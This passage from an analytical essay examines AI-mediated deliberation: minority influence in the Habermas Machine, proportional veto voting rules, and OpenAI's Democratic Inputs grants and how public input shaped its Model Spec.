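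In 75 comparison groups, members read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and group agreement did not change. Members could not reply to each other, so this does not test the machine against conversation, although the paper's summary describes it as people directly exchanging views. These groups also skipped the critique phase. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds where a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, which suggests that the mediation process may matter more than who or what does the mediating.

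Tessler and colleagues measured minority influence by converting opinions and group statements into numerical vectors and placing each on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated how much the minority's opinions contributed to the group statement's position. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After critiques, this rose to 0.36, more than their share. The positions are a rough measure, since they correlated at 0.64 with members' own ratings.

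Opinions, however, shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority in 20% to 26%. People in the minority could therefore find their concerns in the statement and still see the group move away from their view. That is not necessarily unfair, because the majority may have had better arguments. But the weight of 0.36 describes only the wording of the statement, not which side gained support.

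The last test was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for such assemblies, selected them to match the UK population. They met for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions, without the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally include. Group agreement rose as before. The researchers found some evidence that opinion across the assembly moved in one direction on five of the questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75% and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit did not change.

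When separate groups all move in the same direction, the machine might be influencing them. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the slant of its statements and the direction groups moved. But the estimated link was positive, and with so few group discussions they could have missed a modest effect.

### An election the minority loses

The average weight of minority opinions doesn't guarantee anything to the minority in a particular group. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection and traces the problem to the Schulze method, a majoritarian rule that will override a large minority to satisfy a slight majority.

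Suppose a group of five is choosing between three statements. Three members rank them A, B, C and the other two rank them C, B, A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so the Schulze method picks A. The Borda count, which here gives two points for a first place and one for a second, also picks A, with 6 points against 5 for B and 4 for C. Both methods pick A even though two of the five members rank it last and nobody ranks B last.

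Chooi and colleagues propose a different standard, the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It contains the options that no coalition can block, when blocking power grows with the coalition's size. A coalition *T* among *n* voters can block an option if all its members prefer every statement in some set *S* to that option, and

$$\text{share of all statements in } S \;>\; 1-\frac{|T|}{n}$$

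To block a statement, a coalition with 40% of the voters must therefore agree that more than 60% of the statements are better. In the example, each statement is a third of the total.

| Statement | Coalition against it | Share of statements they prefer | Share they must exceed | Can they block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The two | 2/3 (B and C) | 3/5 | Yes |
| B | The three | 1/3 (A) | 2/5 | No |
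| B | The two | 1/3 (C) | 3/5 | No |
| C | The three | 2/3 (A and B) | 2/5 | Yes |

Only B is in the core. The five members together cannot block it either, because there is no statement that all of them prefer to it.

The example also shows how the Schulze method's resistance to exaggeration can disadvantage a minority. If the two dissenters pretend that B is their favourite, B wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6. Under the Schulze method, they can't change the result however they rank the statements, because the other three voters are enough to make A beat every other statement.

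### Simulated voters and the choice of drafts

To see how often voting rules fail this standard, Chooi and colleagues used a language model to play 100 voters with varied backgrounds, write one statement for each and rank all 100 statements as each voter would. Each voting rule had to pick a winner using data from only 20 voters and 20 statements. The researchers scored the winner by its critical epsilon, the smallest amount that, when added to the right-hand side of the blocking condition, leaves no coalition able to block the winner. A statement in the core scores 0. In the five-person election, A scores 2/3 − 3/5, or about 0.067.

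| Rule | Mean critical epsilon, abortion | Mean critical epsilon, healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0003 |
| Borda | 0.0075 | 0.0005 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0030 |
| Instant runoff | 0.0203 | 0.0063 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0158 |
| A random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0082 |

Veto by consumption always picks a statement from the core of the ballots it is given, so it should do well on this measure. The paper also describes a simpler, related rule in which randomly chosen voters take turns deleting the remaining statement they like least until one is left.

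The Schulze method did over ten times worse than the veto rule on abortion, but its figure of 0.0108 is still small. On average, ignoring about one voter in 100 would have stopped any coalition from blocking the winner. On the five other topics the figure was 0.004 or less. These results suggest that elections as lopsided as the one above are uncommon, at least among simulated voters. Real people may be harder to reconcile. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave simulated participants the starting answers of real ones and found that the simulated groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the real ones. Those groups discussed a logic puzzle, while the simulated voters on abortion only ranked statements, so the error may not be the same size here. Chooi and colleagues also found that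 the voting rules ranked in the same order on real preference data.

The measure also depends on which statements the language model generates. Suppose it adds a near-copy of A to the five-person election, making four statements. The two dissenters still prefer B and C to both versions of A, but that is now only half of the statements and they need more than three-fifths, so they can no longer block both versions. The other three members prefer both versions of A to B, and half is more than the two-fifths they need, so they can block B. The core switches from B to A even though no one's preferences have changed.

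The Schulze method was meant to prevent this kind of interference. Chooi and colleagues consider the dependence useful, because the mix of drafts shows which statements are fringe. They imagine a model that writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult and everyone considers the neutral statements interchangeable, the Schulze method elects the insult. Under the veto core, even 2% of the voters could block it, because they prefer the other 99% of the statements. But Chooi and colleagues accept that the mix must be broadly acceptable to the voters, so someone has to choose a model and a prompt that everybody trusts.

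That trust could be misplaced. In another simulation, Chooi and colleagues limited the electorate to conservative voters and asked a language model to write a common-ground statement on abortion. Even after seeing 20 statements and how 20 voters ranked them, the model produced statements with a mean critical epsilon of 0.198, slightly worse than choosing one of the voters' statements at random (0.175). The veto rule scored 0.0013. The Habermas Machine might do better because it uses a model trained for the task and lets people criticise its drafts, but a voting rule can only choose a compromise if the model has written one.

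### Changing the rule and correcting the ballots

The developers had already allowed for a change of voting rule in their essay, before the paper by Chooi and colleagues came out. Since the system counts votes in a separate step, an organiser could replace the Schulze method with a rule that gives minorities more influence. This is an advantage over asking a chatbot for a fair summary, because nobody can see how the chatbot weighs the opinions.

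However, a veto rule would do little for a lone dissenter when people cast real votes. To block one of four statements in a group of five, one person would have to prefer more than four-fifths of the statements to it, which is impossible because there are only three others. Among 16 drafts, the same person could block their bottom three, so most of the protection would have to come from the simulated election, where the ballots are predictions. The protection would also depend on the mix of drafts, and according to the essay, the system did nothing to make them diverse beyond preventing exact duplicates.

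*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the machine infers people's preferences at this stage instead of asking for them. If each of the four statements that members rank comes from its own batch of 16, the system has discarded 60 drafts based on predicted preferences. A member whose views the model misreads may therefore never see the draft they would have liked best. The developers recognise that these errors may affect some people more than others, since language models can be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions.

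That would make the process more accountable, but participants would have to read all 16 drafts to check a predicted ranking of them, and the prediction was meant to spare them that work. The check would also give them another chance to misstate their preferences. The essay concedes that the system assumes people are sincere, and that some might learn to manipulate it after repeated use. Veto rules don't clearly solve this problem. *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020), which introduced veto by consumption, listed the rule's vulnerability to manipulation among the questions not yet studied.

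Larger groups would make errors harder to notice. The experiments used groups of about five, but the developers hope to reach thousands. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had language models summarise 1,000 opinions on each of two questions and found that every model represented people who considered themselves in the minority less well than the rest. The developers propose dividing 1,000 people into tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then repeating the process between tables. If each table used a majoritarian rule, a minority with two seats at every table could lose at all of them and have none of its views carried into the next round.

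### Agreement without conversation

Other critics object to the process itself. A critique in Communications of the ACM argues that people must engage with each other directly to deliberate, because disagreement and emotion help them understand one another's values, and that the machine treats them as "isolated information processors". *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) objects that the machine gives humans a secondary role. Volpe, as reported in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), argues that the machine misapplies the ideas of Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher it is named after, because he did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus.

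The developers reply that common ground can include a clear account of the group's remaining disagreements, and that the statements are proposals for people to amend or reject. They also cite surveys in which participants usually felt they had affected the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure. They accept that private mediation may do little to build trust or empathy between participants. This may be a tolerable loss when the task is to draft rules that strangers can accept. It matters more if the participants must go on living together, or if the aim is for them to understand why others disagree.

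Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg also argue, in a letter to *Science* described in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, that people may trust the machine because they misunderstand design choices such as the ranking method. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements. If they assumed it was neutral, they may have endorsed the statements partly for that reason and not for the text itself.

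No independent team appears to have repeated the experiments with human groups. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, a 2025 paper that reuses the published data, looks for statements that suit the least satisfied member, but it uses a language model's probabilities to measure satisfaction instead of asking people.

Newer work has gone in two directions. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate in people's place, on the grounds that even with an AI mediator, participants must keep reading, writing and coming back. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) instead uses AI to prepare people to deliberate with each other. In a randomised experiment with 1,173 US participants in 391 small groups, some people first talked to a chatbot that helped them examine their own views without steering them. Their discussions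 scored a modest 0.31 standard deviations higher on a standard index of quality than those of groups without this preparation, and the benefit was greatest where members disagreed. They also reported more empathy towards people who dissented, which the critics say private mediation leaves out.

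## What did OpenAI's Democratic Inputs grants produce, and has public input changed deployed models?

Participants in the Habermas Machine study discussed British policy and produced no rules for AI, whereas OpenAI's grant programme concerned model behaviour from the start. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (May 2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding what rules AI systems should follow. Teams could pick from a list of questions, such as when an assistant may give medical advice or how far it should adapt to a user's tastes. They had to involve at least 500 participants, publish their findings by 20 October and release their code. The results would not bind OpenAI, at least for the time being, and the company wrote that better processes mattered more than the answers.

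Nearly 1,000 teams and individuals applied, and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose ten. Their projects were Case Law, Collective Dialogues, Deliberation at Scale, Democratic Fine-Tuning, Energize.AI, Generative Social Choice, Inclusive.AI, Recursive Public, Ubuntu-AI and one by the Philippine news organisation Rappler. OpenAI published the results in January 2024 in *Democratic inputs to AI grant program*. Generative Social Choice, Collective Dialogues and Democratic Fine-Tuning show how much the teams' approaches differed.

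### Several statements instead of one

The method in *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) produces a slate, a short list of statements in which each sizeable group should find one close to its own view, rather than a single text that everyone can accept. With 100 people and five statements, any 20 like-minded people count as a group large enough to deserve a statement.

The process looks for a statement and 20 people such that the lowest rating any of the 20 would give it is as high as possible. It adds that statement to the slate, sets the 20 people aside and searches again among the rest. Fish and colleagues prove that the finished slate meets a standard they call balanced justified representation. For *n* people and *k* statements, it must be possible to assign each statement to an equal share of the people so that no group *S*, alternative statement α and rating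 θ satisfy

$$|S|\ge\frac{n}{k}\quad\text{and}\quad u_i(\alpha)\ge\theta>u_i(\omega(i))\ \text{ for every } i \text{ in } S$$

where *u<sub>i</sub>* is person *i*'s rating and ω(*i*) is the statement assigned to that person. In other words, no group of 20 can point to a statement that all of them would rate at, say, 5 or higher when all of them rate their assigned statements below 5. The guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* describes the method as the only one so far, as of 2025, with provable guarantees of representation.

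The proof assumes a language model that predicts everybody's ratings perfectly and always writes the best possible statement. In tests by Fish and colleagues, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. A sequel, also called *Generative Social Choice* (2025), proves a weaker guarantee for imperfect models. The gap in ratings it tolerates grows by twice the prediction error plus any shortfall in the statements the model writes. If predictions could be wrong by a full point, the guarantee might not entitle a group to a statement that all its members would rate almost two points higher than the ones they got.

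For the grant, the team surveyed 100 US residents about personalised chatbots and drew up five statements that included concerns about privacy, user control and truthfulness. In a new sample of 100, 75 people said one of the statements captured their opinion "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly".

A second pilot, in August 2024, was about abortion rather than AI behaviour, but it compared the procedure with a single prompt. The researchers assigned 20 new participants to each statement, choosing the assignment that gave the highest average rating. Of the 100 participants, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When the researchers instead gave GPT-4o all the original responses and asked for five statements, the figure was 78. The average ratings were 5.31 and 5.15 on a scale from 0 to 6. The elaborate procedure did slightly better, but its main advantage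 over a single prompt is that outsiders can check the standard it is designed to meet.

This method favors statements that suit a fifth of the people very well over blander ones that would suit everybody fairly well. A group of 19 people in 100 who share a view isn't guaranteed a statement. Three of the five abortion statements were clearly pro-choice, one was pro-life and one was in between. That roughly matches US opinion, but the developer still has to make the hardest choice, which is how a chatbot should answer.

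### Clauses that every listed group supports

The Collective Dialogues team wanted to produce a policy that a company could adopt. Konya and colleagues ran their process three times, asking US participants how AI assistants should handle medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccines.

Each run began with 250 to 300 people, who read background material, answered open questions and voted on one another's answers. Software estimated the votes they had not cast. The team scored each answer by its approval in the demographic group that approved of it least, and GPT-4 turned the highest-scoring answers into policy clauses. GPT-4 also rated how strongly an answer supported a clause, and the team's software multiplied that rating by the answer's score to get a score for the clause.

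This usually produced 30 to 40 clauses, from which the organisers chose 7 to 15. Experts they knew personally suggested revisions, another 250 to 300 participants commented, and then 1,000 people voted on the result. A run took about two weeks and cost roughly $10,000.

| Policy | Participants in all three rounds | Overall support | Lowest support in any group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 1,500 | 75% | 70% (four groups, including women and Black participants) |
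| Wars and conflicts | 1,600 | 81% | 75% (followers of religions other than Christianity) |
| Vaccines | 1,600 | 78% | 72% (Republicans) |

Getting 72% of Republicans and 87% of Democrats to support one policy on vaccine information is impressive. But participants gave their overall verdict after voting on each clause, and support rose every time the team measured it before and after those votes. Participants also had no rival policy to compare it with. The sample was 7% Hispanic, compared with 19% of the population, and was more excited about AI than Americans in general.

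Expert advice sometimes reduced support. Doctors wanted the medical policy to define a trustworthy source, so the team added a ranking that runs from medical society guidelines down to individual doctors' opinions. Only 64% of the final voters supported that clause, the second-lowest figure in the policy. An organiser who cared only about approval would have dropped it, even though it gives the model clearer instructions than the popular clause on advocating a healthy lifestyle.

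The minimum rule scores each clause by its support in the least favourable group, whatever that group's size, so it favours clauses that no listed group dislikes. Konya and colleagues compared 19 overlapping groups, the smallest with about 100 people. In a group that small, a figure of 75% has a standard error of about four points, so the lowest of 19 figures will tend to understate real support.

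A minority that isn't on the list gets no such protection. OpenAI reports that every session included a few people who felt strongly that an assistant shouldn't be stopped from answering certain questions, whatever the reason. If those people are spread across age groups, religions and parties, their objections barely lower any group's approval. Polis forms groups from votes, so it might have identified them, but only if there were enough of them to form a cluster.

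### Asking which value is wiser

Both methods use people's existing opinions largely unchanged. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue that this is a mistake because people's values improve as they learn. They write that picking average or bridging values means choosing "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". They also object that the principles from Collective Constitutional AI were too vague to guide a model in a particular conversation.

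Their project, Democratic Fine-Tuning, recruited 500 Americans matched to the population on age, sex and political affiliation. Participants chose one of three questions a user might put to a chatbot: a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who refuses to do homework, or someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. GPT-4 then interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should consider. If someone answered with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked about choices they had made themselves and what they had paid attention to. Each interview produced a "values card", a short list of things to attend to when responding. One criterion was whether the chatbot could help the girl find more experienced people in her life who could give her perspective.

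Next, GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another. Participants read three of these and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew a link from the first value to the second for a specific context, such as advising someone in distress. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 links.

The researchers used PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages, to find the winning values in each context. Each value passes its score to the values that people judged wiser. Suppose participants judge A wiser than both B and C, and D wiser than A. A has won two comparisons and D only one, but D ranks first because it receives A's score. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and following the referrals, instead of holding a vote.

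They hoped this would give expertise more weight without anyone having to appoint experts, and they found one encouraging example, limited to one value on one question. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. As more votes came in, it rose in the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in the ranking by direct votes.

About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had a fair place in the graph. They judged fairness after seeing their value next to one that others considered wiser and one that others considered less wise, which may have made the placement easier to accept.

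This method rewards values that people endorse after reading a reason to change their minds, so whoever writes the reasons has a lot of influence. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that the model's biases could sway people. The links also rest on few answers, since 500 people reading three stories each can give at most 1,500, an average of 15 for each of the 100 links. Because PageRank passes scores upwards, a doubtful link near the top can change the winner. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on the graph, so participants approved it without seeing how such a model would behave.

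### What OpenAI learned from the grants

Many of the teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day. OpenAI concluded that a process should be thorough enough to reach deeper values that change slowly, and sensitive enough, or repeated often enough, to notice when views shift. Democratic Fine-Tuning looks for these deeper values. On average, 85% of Collective Dialogues participants supported a clause to update the policy as AI and people's understanding of it developed.

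Most grant teams had serious difficulty recruiting people with poor internet access or little experience of digital tools. Some teams also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more likely to approve of how models behaved. Even when people from under-represented countries took part, the software didn't always work well for them. The Rappler team, which held discussions in the Philippines, found it hard to transcribe Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon with available speech recognition tools.

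OpenAI also described a tension between reaching one decision and representing many views. Generative Social Choice represents several views without deciding between them, while Collective Dialogues reaches a decision that doesn't represent the people who reject it. Inclusive.AI tried to record how strongly people felt, which approval votes miss, by giving them tokens to spread across statements. Its participants considered voting methods more democratic and fair when those methods showed strength of feeling and gave everyone an equal say.

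### From public rankings to the Model Spec

After the grants, OpenAI set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its systems. The team's work contributed to the Model Spec, the company's published document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) describes pilots with about 1,000 people that informed some of the changes in that version.

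OpenAI published a larger account, *Collective alignment*, in August 2025. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about the ideal response, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their choices. Participants didn't vote on the Spec or read all of it.

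OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec. When the model was GPT-5 Thinking, its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. If that figure is the share of response pairs that both put in the same order, random guessing would score 50%. Agreement was high on honesty, humility and fairness. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

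The 80% figure is weaker evidence for the Spec than it appears. OpenAI notes that the ranking model's earlier training included data on human preferences, which probably affects how it interprets the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec. Having the same model rank the responses without the Spec would show how much the Spec contributed.

OpenAI turned the rankings into rules in two ways, neither of which used a voting rule like those in Polis or the Habermas Machine. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed edits to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranking model closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed edits, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. For example, the researcher noticed that participants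 would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference that the automated version missed. OpenAI says it concentrated on common preferences. Scoring edits by their overall agreement with participants favours these, because a minority with different preferences would have little effect on the score.

OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals against safety policy, product plans and practical limits, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists a clarification on political content as adopted, and proposals to allow tailored political content and erotica as not adopted. OpenAI was cautious because people had judged single responses without considering risks such as political persuasion targeted at huge numbers of users. It also warned that it was less likely to adopt changes to the rules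 with the most authority, so the public had the best chance of changing defaults that users or developers can already override.

### Evidence of changes in the models themselves

A change to the Model Spec doesn't prove that ChatGPT behaves differently. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the present and that training may lag behind it. OpenAI credits public feedback, including "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs", with many changes to the text. It has also released tests of how well its models comply with the Spec. Comparing results from before and after a change prompted by the public would show whether the change had reached the model, if nothing else relevant had changed in training.

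In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency, as described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Readers now have to search the rewritten document to find out which of the 2025 changes survive.

Anthropic borrowed little from its public constitution, but the borrowing is easier to trace. In the model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, the company reported adding a principle encouraging respect for disability rights, taken from its research on Collective Constitutional AI. This is direct evidence that a public exercise contributed to the training of a widely used model, although it was one principle from a list of 75. When Anthropic published its much longer constitution in January 2026, it described seeking feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, which is a different kind of consultation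 from a public vote.

### Who has the final say

In its 2023 call for proposals, OpenAI named "participation washing" as a danger, meaning consulting people to make a decision look legitimate without giving them any power over it. The 2025 exercise is open to that charge because OpenAI chose the prompts, its model interpreted the Spec, its researchers wrote or supervised the proposals, and its staff decided which to accept. The company could report agreement where the public shared its views and cite safety or feasibility as grounds for rejecting views it didn't share.

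OpenAI's defence is that experiments have to come first. It presented the grants as groundwork for a more ambitious process and as a complement to government regulation. The experiments give this argument some support. If OpenAI had promised in 2023 to obey the results, it would have bound itself to samples that leaned towards AI enthusiasts and to opinions that could change within days. It might also have had to accept a rule that looked harmless in a single conversation but caused damage when applied across millions of them.

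That is a good reason not to make every result binding, but it doesn't justify keeping control of every step indefinitely. The 2023 announcement set no date or standard for giving the results more force. In March 2026, all OpenAI employees could propose changes to the Spec, and a cross-departmental group approved the final version. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, under the October update, OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, while developers and users direct the models within them.

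OpenAI could share some control without promising to adopt whatever participants choose. It acknowledges that it never asked the 2025 participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. It could let them vote on the wording before its internal review and publish the result next to its decision, so that people could at least see when it had refused. Fish and colleagues suggest a similar check on the AI's part of the work. Participants would vote on the AI's slate alongside their own statements, and the organiser would adopt the slate only if no sufficiently large group preferred one of those statements to what the group had been given.
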